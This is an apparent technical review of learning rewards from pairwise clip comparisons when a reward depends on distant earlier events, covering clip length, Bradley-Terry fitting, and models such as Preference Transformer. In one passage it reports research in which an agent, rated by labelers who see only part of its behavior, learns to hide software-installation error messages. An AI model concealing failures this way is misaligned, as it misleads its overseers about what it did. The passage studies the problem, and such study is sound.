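# Choosing clip length and shared-prefix comparisons to detect rewards that depend on distant earlier events

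## Rewards that depend on earlier events, and what a comparison of clips measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, for each step it takes in an environment, and training changes its behavior to increase the total reward. The reward is easy to write down for a board game but not for a task like cleaning a table, so researchers often learn it from people instead. They show someone two recordings of the agent's behavior, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. Developers of language models do much the same with pairs of written replies.

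The recordings are usually short, which is a problem when the value of an event depends on something that happened long before. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A ten-second recording of the patient swallowing a pill looks the same whether the previous pill was taken one hour earlier or nine.

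### From answers to numbers

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode. A segment, or clip, is a stretch of consecutive steps from a trajectory. The labeler is the person or AI model that picks the better of two clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. Its clips of simulated robots and Atari games lasted one to two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and made several hundred to several thousand comparisons for each task, for a total of between half an hour and five hours of human time.

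To get from answers to rewards they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from the 1950s that works like the Elo ratings of chess players. Each clip $\sigma$ has a value $G(\sigma)$, and the chance that the labeler prefers clip 1 to clip 2 depends only on the difference:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(\sigma_1)-G(\sigma_2))}}, \qquad G(\sigma) = \sum_{t \in \sigma} r(s_t, a_t)$$

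Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and its sum over the clip is the partial return. If two clips have equal partial returns, each is preferred with probability 50%. A difference of 1 raises the probability of preferring the better clip to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%.

The formula can also be inverted, so that if labelers prefer clip 1 with probability $p$, then $G(\sigma_1)-G(\sigma_2)$ equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Repeating a comparison often enough therefore measures the difference in value between the two clips. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) does this by giving the same pair to several evaluators and applying the inverted formula to the fraction who prefer the first clip.

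For the same difference in reward, careful labelers choose the higher-reward clip more consistently than careless ones, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a scale, which is usually set to 1. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. At that rate, a true reward difference of 1 produces a 71% preference, but inverting the formula without accounting for random answers gives a difference of 0.89.

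Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate a result of Skalse and colleagues that if labelers see whole trajectories and follow the formula, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every trajectory up to one constant added to all of them, which is enough to work out the best policy. Comparisons between clips of equal length determine less, even for simple rewards, because they don't fix the zero point of the per-step reward. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every step leaves all these comparisons the same, but an agent that earns 0.1 per step has a reason to prolong the episode. The ambiguity does no harm if every episode has the same length.

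Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that labelers don't add up rewards but judge regret, which is how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and stops before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would prefer the second. Write $V^*(s)$ for the total reward that the best policy collects from state $s$ onward. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the regret of a clip is $V^*(\text{start}) - [G(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end})]$, and labelers prefer the clip with less regret. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return in a grid-world delivery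 task. The two models predict the same preferences if outcomes are deterministic, both clips start in the same state and both run to the end of the episode. Assmus and colleagues observe that partial return remains the common assumption. It is also easier to reason with, but a labeler who judges regret can make a test for history dependence misleading.

### Rewards with a memory

Take an episode of 100 steps in which an agent moves about a room. At step 35 it may pick up a key. At step 65 it may enter a treasure zone. Entering pays 1 if the agent took the key and 0 if it did not, and nothing else pays anything. The state records the agent's position and no more. (This is a simplified version of the Key task of Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, where every step inside the treasure zone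 pays.)

The agent's position and move at step 65 do not determine whether the reward is 1 or 0. Let $x_t$ be the state and action at step $t$. A Markov reward has the form $r(x_t)$, so it depends only on the present step. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward has the form $r(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. The lag is the number of steps between the earlier event and the later step whose reward it changes. In the example, the lag is 30.

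No choice of Markov reward can imitate this one, and a little algebra proves it. (The argument is elementary and made for the example; it assumes four trajectories that match except around steps 35 and 65.)

| | No treasure | Treasure |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 0 | 0 |
| Key | 0 | 1 |

A Markov reward adds $a$ for the detour to the key and $b$ for the detour to the treasure, whatever else happens. A trajectory with only the key or only the treasure should be worth 0, so $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. The trajectory with both is then also worth 0, but it should be worth 1.

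Enlarging the state makes the reward Markov again. Let $m_t$ be a memory state, a summary of the past that holds everything the later reward depends on, with an update rule $m_t = \delta(m_{t-1}, x_t)$. The reward becomes $R(x_t, m_t)$, which depends only on the present step and the present memory. In the example, one bit is enough. It starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent takes the key, and stays at 1. Thiébaux and colleagues use the same method for a reward given only the first time the agent reaches a goal. Whether a reward counts as history-dependent therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. If the room's designer had included "holding the key", there would be no dependence on earlier events to detect.

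A memory state always exists, since the entire history can serve as one, but the entire history is a poor choice because it separates far more cases than the reward does. If the agent has five possible moves at each step, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of moves before step 65, and the reward depends only on which of two groups the sequence belongs to. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result, in which part of the learning guarantee grows polynomially with episode length but would grow exponentially if the learner treated the whole history as the state.

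A popular compact alternative is the reward machine, a small diagram of memory states with arrows between them. In the coffee-delivery example from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), picking up coffee moves the machine to another state, and reaching the office earns a reward only from that state. This has the same structure as the key and treasure example. Because the diagram is finite, it can't express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a place. An engineer can write the machine by hand, and *RM-VLM* (2026) builds one from a description of the task in ordinary language, but both methods require somebody to know already what the reward depends on, while comparisons are for cases where nobody can say what it depends on.

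The memory may also sit in the labeler's head. Kausik and colleagues have in mind a reader whose mood shifts while reading a long answer and colors the verdict on the rest of it. When labelers watch whole trajectories, Early and colleagues point out, the mathematics is the same for a memory in the room and a memory in the mind. With clips I would not treat them as the same

, because a mood can reflect only what the labeler has watched, while the agent holds the key whether or not anyone saw it.

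### Existence, lag and event

Knox and colleagues use "identify" to mean being able to recover something from unlimited data of a given kind. If comparisons of that kind don't identify something, it stays unknown no matter how many labels the designer collects. When a reward depends on history, it helps to be clear about what one hopes to identify.

The least ambitious goal is to establish that the treasure's value depends on something that happened earlier. The designer would then know that a Markov reward is inadequate, but not how much of the past matters.

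From the lag, the designer knows how far back to look, but not which event affected the reward. Around step 35 the agent took the key, but it may also have turned left or brushed a wall. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) includes a mining task in which the agent finds either gold or platinum and is rewarded only when it reaches the market. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so two trips can have the same lag but different rewards.

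Knowing which event matters does not always determine the lag. If a key counts whenever the agent took it, the lag can be 30 in one trajectory and 50 in another, with a reward of 1 in both, so the memory state needs only one bit. For the care robot, the reward depends on the time since the last pill, so the memory state must track that time.

### The part of the past that a clip leaves out

Suppose a clip runs from step 51 to step 80 and shows the agent entering the treasure zone, but the key comes 16 steps before the clip's first frame. The definition of partial return doesn't yet give a value for this clip, because the reward at step 65 depends on all 65 steps up to that point and the clip shows only the last 15. The labeler has to assume something about the other 50, knowingly or not.

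A labeler can treat the missing past as empty, as if the episode began with the clip. The memory bit then has its starting value, "no key", so the treasure is worth 0. Learning algorithms can do this too. Christiano and colleagues suggested using a recurrent network, which carries a summary forward from step to step, to model a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations. If the summary is reset at the first frame of each clip, the network treats the past as empty, regardless of what the labeler did.

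Alternatively, the labeler can guess whether the agent took the key. Lang and colleagues model a labeler who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares expected returns under that belief. In this model, the treasure in the clip is worth $q$, the probability the labeler gives to the agent having taken the key. With $q = 0.4$, labelers would prefer the clip to one of aimless wandering about 60% of the time. The labeler's guess can vary between clips, because an agent that heads straight for the treasure looks like one that has the key. It can also change during training. As the agent improves, more of its visits to the treasure follow a visit to the key, and a labeler who notices will raise $q$.

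Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study beliefs about what comes after a clip rather than before it. In their model, the labeler adds an estimate of future reward to the partial return. Such a labeler would favor a clip that ends with the key in hand, even though the clip contains no reward.

The remaining option is to tell the labeler what happened earlier, either with a caption stating that the agent has the key or by showing the earlier steps without asking for a judgment of them. As a precedent, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) considers users whose driving preferences shift with the behavior they have just seen. It presents queries in sequence so that an earlier trajectory influences how the user judges later ones.

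The value of the clip from step 51 to step 80 comes out differently each time:

| Treatment of the unseen past | Agent had taken the key | Agent had not |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Guessed, with the same belief $q$ for both | $q$ | $q$ |
| Told | 1 | 0 |

A designer can probably influence which row applies. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed one group of labelers each clip's partial return and another group its regret, without telling either group to use the number. Each group's choices became more consistent with the number it saw. Training people to judge by partial return or by regret also worked within the same task. When the task changed, the training for partial return still worked but the training for regret did not, perhaps because regret is tiring to compute. It is a reasonable guess that a caption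 about a key would also work, but none of these interventions concerned events before a clip.

Leaving the matter open is risky because the learning algorithm relies on an assumption about what labelers saw. Suppose labelers guess about what they didn't see, while the algorithm fits a Markov reward as though they had seen everything relevant. The fitted reward for the treasure will be $q$ whether or not the agent has the key, so an agent trained on that reward has no reason to fetch the key. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when labelers see only part of the behavior and the algorithm does not account for this, training favors whatever looks best to the labelers. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages. If labelers take a log without errors as evidence of a successful installation, the agent learns to hide the errors.

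## What a clip of a given length can and cannot show

A clip of $L$ consecutive steps can contain two events $d$ steps apart only if $L$ is greater than $d$. In the running example, the agent takes the key at step 35 and enters the treasure zone at step 65, so a labeler needs a clip of at least 31 steps to see both. If every clip is shorter than that, no number of comparisons will reveal that the treasure's value depends on the key.

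We can prove this by finding a different reward that would produce the same answers. (This proof is not from a published source. It assumes that the lag is always 30, that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that their answers depend only on the steps in the clip, and that they make the same assumption about the unseen past every time.) Suppose the clips are 25 steps long. The true reward is 1 for the treasure with the key and 0 without it. A rival reward gives a fixed amount $c$ for the treasure, with or without the key. A labeler who treats the unseen past as empty values the treasure at 0 in every clip, which matches the rival reward with $c = 0$. A labeler who averages over possible pasts, and knows that 40% of runs hold the key, values the treasure at 0.4 in every clip, which matches $c = 0.4$. In both cases, the true reward and its rival predict the same probabilities for every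 pair of clips, so collecting more labels would make the estimates of those probabilities more precise but could not distinguish the two rewards.

The proof doesn't apply if a caption says that the agent has the key, because the answer then depends on something outside the clip. It also doesn't apply if the picture shows the key in the agent's hand, because the memory is then part of the current frame. Some systems depend on the picture containing this information. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists RL-VLM-F, which learns from a vision-language model's preferences between pairs of observations. Each observation is in effect a one-step clip, so it can't show a dependence on past events that left no trace in the picture.

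If labelers look ahead, as in Marklund and Van Roy's model, their answers to short clips show that the key is worth having. But labelers who valued the key for its own sake would give the same answers, so the answers don't identify the link between the key and the treasure.

### What agents learn from short clips

Suppose the clips are 25 steps long and the labelers judge each clip as if nothing happened before it. Every clip is then worth 0, so the labelers choose between clips at random. With unlimited labels, the learned reward would be the same for every step, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any place. With a few hundred labels, clips from some places will be chosen more often by chance, and the agent will go to those places. The designer can notice this failure because the labelers show no consistent preferences.

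Labelers who average cause a failure that is harder to notice. The agent skips the key and goes straight to the treasure, which earns 0.4 per episode under the learned reward but 0 under the true reward. The failure is hard to spot because the labels show a clear preference, the model fits them as well as any model could, and the agent reliably reaches the place labelers seemed to like.

Continuing to collect labels on the new agent's behavior may expose the problem without helping to fix it. The agent now holds the key in fewer runs, so labelers who track this lower their estimate of that share from 40% toward zero, and the treasure loses its learned value too. An agent that was trained on the correct reward and remembers whether it holds the key would fetch the key first and earn 1.

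### How often a random clip shows both events

Making the clips longer than the lag is necessary, but many of them will still miss one of the events. A trajectory of $T$ steps has $T-L+1$ possible clips of length $L$, one for each starting step. If the earlier event happens at step $i$, a clip starting at step $s$ contains both events when

$$i+d-L+1 \;\le\; s \;\le\; i$$

This leaves $L-d$ suitable starting steps. The share of clips that contain both events is therefore

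$$\frac{L-d}{T-L+1}$$

(This is a counting argument made here, with no published source. It assumes that every starting step is equally likely, that $L$ is greater than $d$, and that the events are far enough from the ends of the trajectory for all $L-d$ starting steps to exist.)

The table gives the results for the example, with $T = 100$ and $d = 30$. The last column drops the assumption about the ends. Any clip of $L$ steps contains $L-d$ pairs of steps that are $d$ apart, and the trajectory contains $T-d$ such pairs, so a designer who doesn't know where the events fall can expect a share $(L-d)/(T-d)$ of clips to contain both.

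| Clip length | Clips that show both events | Clips with the treasure that also show the key | Average over all positions of the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 of 76 | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| 40 | 10 of 61 (16%) | 10 of 36 (28%) | 14% |
| 60 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 30 of 36 (83%) | 43% |
| 100 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

At 31 steps, the shortest length that can show both events, one clip in 70 does. Lengthening clips by half, from 40 steps to 60, raises the share from 16% to 73%. The example is favorable because the events are in the middle of the episode. If the agent took the key at step 5 and reached the treasure at step 35, only 5 of the 61 clips of length 40 would show both. The formula also stops applying once every possible clip contains both events, which in the example (steps 35 and 65) happens at 66 steps.

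These shares apply only to runs in which the agent takes the key and then reaches the treasure. If this happens in one run in ten, fewer than 2% of all 40-step clips show the dependence. Longer clips would help, but they take more time to judge, and Christiano and colleagues found them less informative per frame.

The third column matters for fitting the reward. Even at 40 steps, 26 of the 36 clips that show the treasure leave out the key. Labelers who assume nothing happened before the clip will value the treasure at 0 in those 26 clips and at 1 in the other 10. A Markov model has to give the treasure the same value in all 36 clips, so it fits a value between 0 and 1. A model that processes each clip from its first frame can fit all 36.

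### The limit of the data and the limit of the model

Clip length limits what labelers can reveal. The reward model is separately limited by how many past steps it takes as input when it assigns a reward. A Markov model takes none, so it would miss the key even if labelers judged whole trajectories.

When a model does read the past, its rewards on long trajectories depend on how the designer applies it. If a model trained on 40-step clips reads the latest 40 steps each time it assigns a reward, then at step 65 it reads steps 26 to 65, which include the key. If the designer instead cuts the trajectory into blocks of 40 steps, the key falls in steps 1 to 40 and the treasure in steps 41 to 80, so the same trained model treats the agent as having no key.

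A model may also use events from further back than its training clips reach. Suppose the agent can take the key at any time before the treasure, so that some runs have lags of 10 or 20 steps, which 25-step clips can show. A recurrent network trained on these clips might learn to remember the key for the rest of the episode, and it would then reward the treasure correctly at a lag of 30. But labelers who assume nothing happened before the clip would give the same labels if the key expired after 24 steps, so how the network treats longer lags depends on its design and training procedure.

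*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) describes the same limit when inferring a reward machine from an agent's policy, meaning the actions the agent takes after each history of states. If the histories are shorter than a sufficient depth, several candidate machines can remain. The paper proposes extending selected histories, choosing pairs that about half the candidates treat as equivalent. Demonstrations have the same problem. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), the learner needs the relevant history as well as the action an expert took in each state.

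### Labels on whole trajectories

Early and colleagues avoided the data limit by labeling whole trajectories, so their experiments are a fairly clean test of the models. Four of their five tasks take place in a simulated room and last 100 steps, and the state in those four contains only the agent's position.

- Key is the task from which the running example comes.
- In Charger, the payment per step grows with the time the agent has spent in a charging zone.
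- In Timer, the treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step after that.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- The fifth task, Lunar Lander, lasts up to 500 steps. The craft must spend 50 steps on its landing pad, then take off again and hover.

The models learned to predict each trajectory's true total reward, which a program calculated, instead of learning from comparisons. Each of the four room tasks had 5,000 trajectories.

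The Markov baseline scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other three models use an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The first of them, the embedding LSTM, predicts the total from the memory's final contents and works out each step's reward by subtracting successive predictions. The instance LSTM predicts a reward at every step and adds these up. The last model does the same but also passes the current step directly to the output, so that the memory only has to hold the past. These are the mean squared errors on the Key task, averaged over ten training runs:

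| Model | Error in total reward | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Markov baseline | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Embedding LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Instance LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Instance LSTM with direct connection | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The Markov baseline's error in predicting the total is about twenty times the last model's. The embedding LSTM predicts the total best, but its rewards for individual steps are almost as inaccurate as the baseline's. A designer who checked only how well each model predicts the total would have picked the embedding LSTM, even though an agent learns from the rewards for individual steps. The last model's two-number memory clearly separated steps with the key from steps without it.

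Agents trained on the true reward still did poorly when they had no information about the hidden past. Early and colleagues therefore gave their agents the LSTM's memory along with its rewards. Agents using the last model came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them in Timer and Lunar Lander.

Two features of the setup make the problem easier than it would be in practice. First, the models learn from total rewards, which are much more informative than verdicts on which of two clips is better. Early and colleagues leave comparisons and human labelers to future work. Second, they balanced the data using knowledge of the answer. For the Key task, they generated random behavior and kept trajectories until a quarter had no key, a quarter had the key but no treasure, and half had both in the right order. A designer who doesn't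 know that the key matters can't do this. The method tolerated a lot of label noise, though. On most measures, 30% or more of the labels had to be swapped before the last model did as badly as the baseline did with perfect labels.

In Lunar Lander, some training runs got stuck at a poor solution even though the labels covered the whole episode, which shows a limit of the model separate from label coverage. The published errors come from the best five of ten runs.

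### Preference Transformer

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) fits a history-dependent reward to comparisons made by people. Its model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and gives each step of a clip a reward that may depend on all earlier steps in the clip. A second layer uses the whole clip to weight each step, so a fall or a sharp turn can count for more than ordinary walking. The clip's value in the Bradley–Terry formula is the weighted sum of these rewards.

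The labelers were the researchers themselves. They compared clips of 100 steps, which lasted three seconds. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, and the researchers answered 100 questions for each medium-sized maze dataset and 1,000 for each large one. They then trained agents on the learned rewards. For comparison they did the same with a Markov model and with an LSTM adapted from Early and colleagues, and they repeated everything with a script in place of the human labelers. The script preferred whichever clip had the higher total under the benchmark's own reward, which is Markov. These are the average scores in AntMaze:

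| Reward model | Human labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 20.16 | 26.31 |
| LSTM | 24.29 | 38.97 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.35 | 50.00 |

Agents trained directly on the benchmark's reward scored 58.79. With human labels, Preference Transformer closed most of the gap to that score, while the Markov model remained far below it.

No labeler saw more than 100 steps at a time, and the model reads only the latest 100 steps when it assigns a reward. An event 100 or more steps earlier therefore could not have affected the labelers' preferences or the model's rewards.

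The scores are weak evidence even for dependence within the 100 steps. The scripted labels don't depend on history, yet Preference Transformer beat the Markov model by almost as much with them as with human labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history lets the model produce a better-shaped reward, meaning one that gives the agent more helpful guidance along the way. The LSTM also receives the history, but with human labels it scored only four points more than the Markov model. This suggests that something else in the transformer's design helps, possibly the weights. The agents received only the current state. When Kim and colleagues added the previous step's predicted reward to the agents' input, the AntMaze average fell to 37.79. They attribute the drop to a training algorithm tuned for agents without memory.

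A smaller demonstration in the same work is more convincing. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do a double backflip in a single jump. A reward for this has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed. The robot's current position doesn't reveal that number, but the relevant history fits inside a clip. An agent with a Markov reward failed to learn the trick.

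*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result on walking and hopping tasks. With crowdsourced labels on 200-step clips, Preference Transformer's rewards trained worse agents than a Markov network's did. Tu and colleagues plotted both rewards over a hopping run of 712 steps. The Markov reward followed the jumps, the landings and the final fall. The transformer's reward barely responded to them, and over the first 600 steps it rose and fell in a cycle of 200 steps. Tu and colleagues think the transformer failed to handle positions later than any it had met in training. Cutting a long run into 200-step pieces avoids this, but the model then starts afresh with each piece, which produces the cycle. These problems come from the model, and neither study used a task with a known dependence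 on distant events, so their disagreement is only weak evidence about how much human preferences depend on distant events.

### Later models

Later work has mostly kept the transformer and improved other parts of the method. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds an uncertainty estimate to each reward so that the model copes better with wrong labels. It uses clips of 50 steps for one set of robot-arm tasks and 100 for another, with scripted labels for the baselines. *PrefMMT* (2024) models how states and actions interact over time. *PrefMoE* (2026) builds on that design and allows for labelers who apply different criteria. It describes transformers as a way to capture "long-range dependencies in preference judgments". When any such model learns from clips, the labels can support this claim only for dependencies that fit within a clip, even if the network can process longer sequences.

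In other work the comparisons come from a formal description of the task. *RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions much like a reward machine, to decide which of two trajectory segments is better. It proves that the method finds a nearly optimal policy for a history-dependent goal, assuming consistent preferences, a reward model flexible enough to represent the goal, and sufficient exploration. The method needs no human labels, but the automaton has the same drawback as a hand-written reward machine. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) instead recovers a reward machine from comparisons of sequences. But it also needs a teacher who can confirm a proposed machine or supply a counterexample, which is hard for someone who can't say what the reward depends on.

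A third approach gets the memory from a model of the environment instead of from the labels. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), this model computes a belief state, which is a probability for each possible hidden state of the world given everything observed so far. The reward depends on the belief state, and comparisons of whole trajectories determine only how much each of its features contributes. Errors in the environment model cause errors in the beliefs, and the paper analyzes how these carry over into the reward. In the key example, this method would work well if the environment model already tracked who holds the key.

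### The missing experiment

The obvious test would be to build in a dependence at a known lag, vary the clip length from below the lag to well above it, and see when the models begin to find it. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Several studies do vary the clip length, but on tasks without a known long-range dependence:

| Study | Clip lengths in steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | 1 to 20 | Longer clips helped in three of four analyses, by amounts from large to minor |
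| *Hindsight PRIORs* | 50 and 200 | Consistent performance |
| *LEMUR* | 1, 35 and 50 | Performance held up with shorter clips, with some gain from longer ones |
| *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* | 25 and 200 | Comparable in most cases |

Knox and colleagues used synthetic labels. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) tested a method that uses a model of the environment to pick out the important states in a clip. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns several objectives at once, used 300 questions per teacher at every clip length and suggests that longer clips may help by giving more context. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) hypothesized that longer clips would do better. It attributes the lack of a difference to walking being repetitive, so that a short clip already shows what matters. That explanation is plausible, and it is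 also why these results should not reassure anyone whose task resembles the key and the treasure.

*PAWS* (2026) trains a transformer on 500 comparisons of 64-step clips, then uses segments of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps to update the agent's policy. The success rate falls with each reduction. Because the labeled clips are always 64 steps long, the decline reflects how the agent uses what the model has learned and doesn't show how clip length affects what labelers can reveal.

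The missing experiment could be run with existing tools. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) provides a wrapper, software placed around an existing task, that delays every reward by a chosen number of steps. A delay of 30 makes each reward depend on what happened exactly 30 steps earlier. But the delay doesn't change which policy is best, so a model without memory could assign each reward to the earlier step that earned it and still train a good agent. An experimenter would need to check the predicted rewards as well as the agent's score, or use the Key task, where ignoring the past leads to the wrong behavior.

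A script that labels clips by adding up the environment's rewards will include rewards for events that happened before the clip began, which a person watching the clip wouldn't know about. To imitate a labeler who assumes nothing happened before the clip, the script has to leave those rewards out. If the lag between an event and its reward is 30 steps, every model should then fail with 30-step clips. Success becomes possible with 31-step clips, but so few of them show both the event and its reward that a model might need a very large number of labels to find the dependence.

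## Choosing the clip length under a fixed labeling budget

Whole trajectories are the best clips for showing events, because every lag fits inside them. But longer clips take longer to watch, and a verdict on one leaves more doubt about which steps earned it. Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly on tasks where the past doesn't matter, and the lengths they recommend can be too short for tasks where it does.

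### The total and its split

Comparisons of whole trajectories determine each trajectory's total reward (up to a constant), but not how the total splits over the steps. Working out that split is called credit assignment. For example, two reward functions can give every whole trajectory the same total but split it differently. One gives 1 when the agent enters the treasure zone with the key. The other gives 0.3 for taking the key and 0.7 for entering the treasure zone with it, and subtracts 0.3 at the last step if the agent took the key but never used it.

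| Trajectory | All at the treasure | Split |
|---|---|---|
| No key, with or without treasure | 0 | 0 |
| Key, no treasure | 0 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |
| Key, then treasure | 1 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |

Every whole trajectory has the same total under both, so no number of labels on whole trajectories will tell them apart.

The ambiguity has an exact form. (The derivation is elementary and made here; it allows rewards to depend on the whole history.) Let $\phi_t$ be any quantity computed from the first $t$ steps that equals 0 before the episode starts and 0 again when it ends. Adding $\phi_t - \phi_{t-1}$ to the reward at every step changes the value of a clip from step $a$ to step $b$ by

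$$\sum_{t=a}^{b} (\phi_t - \phi_{t-1}) = \phi_b - \phi_{a-1}$$

For a whole trajectory, this is 0. Conversely, if two rewards give every whole trajectory the same total, the running total of their difference is such a $\phi$, so every ambiguity of this kind has this form. In the example, $\phi$ is 0.3 while the agent holds an unused key and 0 otherwise. A clip that starts before the agent picks up the key and ends before it uses the key totals 0 under one reward and 0.3 under the other. Shorter clips can therefore distinguish the two rewards, especially if the clips overlap, as the next section explains.

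An agent that perfectly maximized its undiscounted total reward would behave the same way under both rewards. Most agents discount, though, giving less weight to later rewards. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%. For an agent standing beside the key, 30 steps before the treasure, the treasure is worth 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21 under the first reward. Under the split reward, the key and the treasure together are worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.21 ≈ 0.45. If the agent could earn 0.3 immediately by doing something else, it would skip the key under the first reward and fetch it under the split reward.

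Developers of language models have the same problem when they collect one verdict per reply. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) cuts each reply into phrases, starting a new one wherever the next word is hard to predict. It fits a reward to each phrase so that the average over a reply reproduces the verdicts, then divides each phrase's reward evenly among its tokens. The method did well on three benchmarks. But the labels constrain only the average, so the split among phrases depends on the model and on where the reply is cut.

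*PAWS* measures what an agent loses by relying on a division of a clip's total among its steps that the labels don't determine. It learns from clip comparisons how much better each action is than the average action in that state. It then trains the agent to imitate recorded behavior, giving more weight to better behavior. The weight can come from each step's estimated value or from the clip's total, in which case every step in the clip gets the same weight. With 500 comparisons per task, agents trained with clip totals succeeded 78% of the time over ten robot-arm tasks. Agents trained with step values succeeded 63% of the time with a transformer as the value model and 67% with a simpler network.

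The gap between training on step values and training on clip totals depends on clip length. In another experiment, *PAWS* used 10,000 pairs of 64-step clips, 20,000 pairs of 32-step clips, and so on, to keep the total footage about the same. Training on step values got much worse as soon as the clips were longer than one step, and most of the decline occurred by about 16 steps. Training on clip totals was much more stable. In the test that kept the labeled clips at 64 steps and shortened only the pieces the agent learned from, success fell from 78.2% with 64-step pieces to 64.3% with 8-step pieces.

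The setup of these experiments somewhat favors clip totals. The recorded behavior came from four policies of different skill, so a good step usually had other good steps around it, and *PAWS* acknowledges that step values may work better when clips mix good and bad actions. The labels came from an expert program's judgment of each action in its current state, so they didn't depend on history. If they had, there would be another reason to train on long pieces, because a 64-step piece that contains both the key and the treasure also reinforces fetching the key, which a 16-step piece around the treasure can't do.

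### Labels, footage and time

The best clip length depends on whether the labeling budget fixes the number of answers, the amount of footage or the number of working hours.

Christiano and colleagues made short clips standard, using clips of 25 steps in Atari games and 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks. Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work in less than ten times the human time, so each answer took less than a tenth as long. They also tried single frames on the robot tasks, with 700 simulated labels. The agents did much worse, and matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons.

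Between these extremes, Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. A designer who pays per answer should therefore prefer longer clips than one who pays for footage. For a budget measured in working hours, the researchers used response times to choose the clip length. People needed a while to understand the situation even when clips were very short, but with longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportionality held.

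The rule makes sense for ordinary rewards. Below that length, extra frames add almost no labeling time. Above it, each extra frame adds as much time as the one before but less information. This reasoning fails for a reward with a lag of 30 steps, because extra frames start to reveal the dependence only when the clip reaches 31 steps. A designer following the rule could easily choose 25 steps and would be unable to detect the problem from the labelers' response times.

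Knox and colleagues fixed the number of answers instead. They simulated labelers on 30 randomly generated versions of their grid-world delivery task, with clips of 1 to 20 steps and between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, they ranked the clip lengths by how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behavior, and measured how well this ranking agreed with the order of the lengths. The measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if longer clips always did better and 0 if length made no difference. These are the averages over the seven dataset sizes:

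| Simulated labelers | Judging partial return | Judging regret |
|---|---|---|
| Never err | 0.80 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Err at random, as in the Bradley–Terry model | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Longer clips helped most when labelers judged partial return and never made mistakes, probably because error-free answers show only which clip is better, not by how much. Suppose crossing a road cell gives a reward of −1 and crossing a muddy cell gives either −1.5 or −3. With one-step clips, labelers always prefer the road, so an agent can't learn from their answers whether to cross one muddy cell or go around it over two road cells. With two-step clips, labelers can compare two road cells with one muddy cell followed by a cell with zero reward, which shows which route is better. When labelers err at random, how often they prefer the better clip indicates the size of the difference, so clip length matters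 less.

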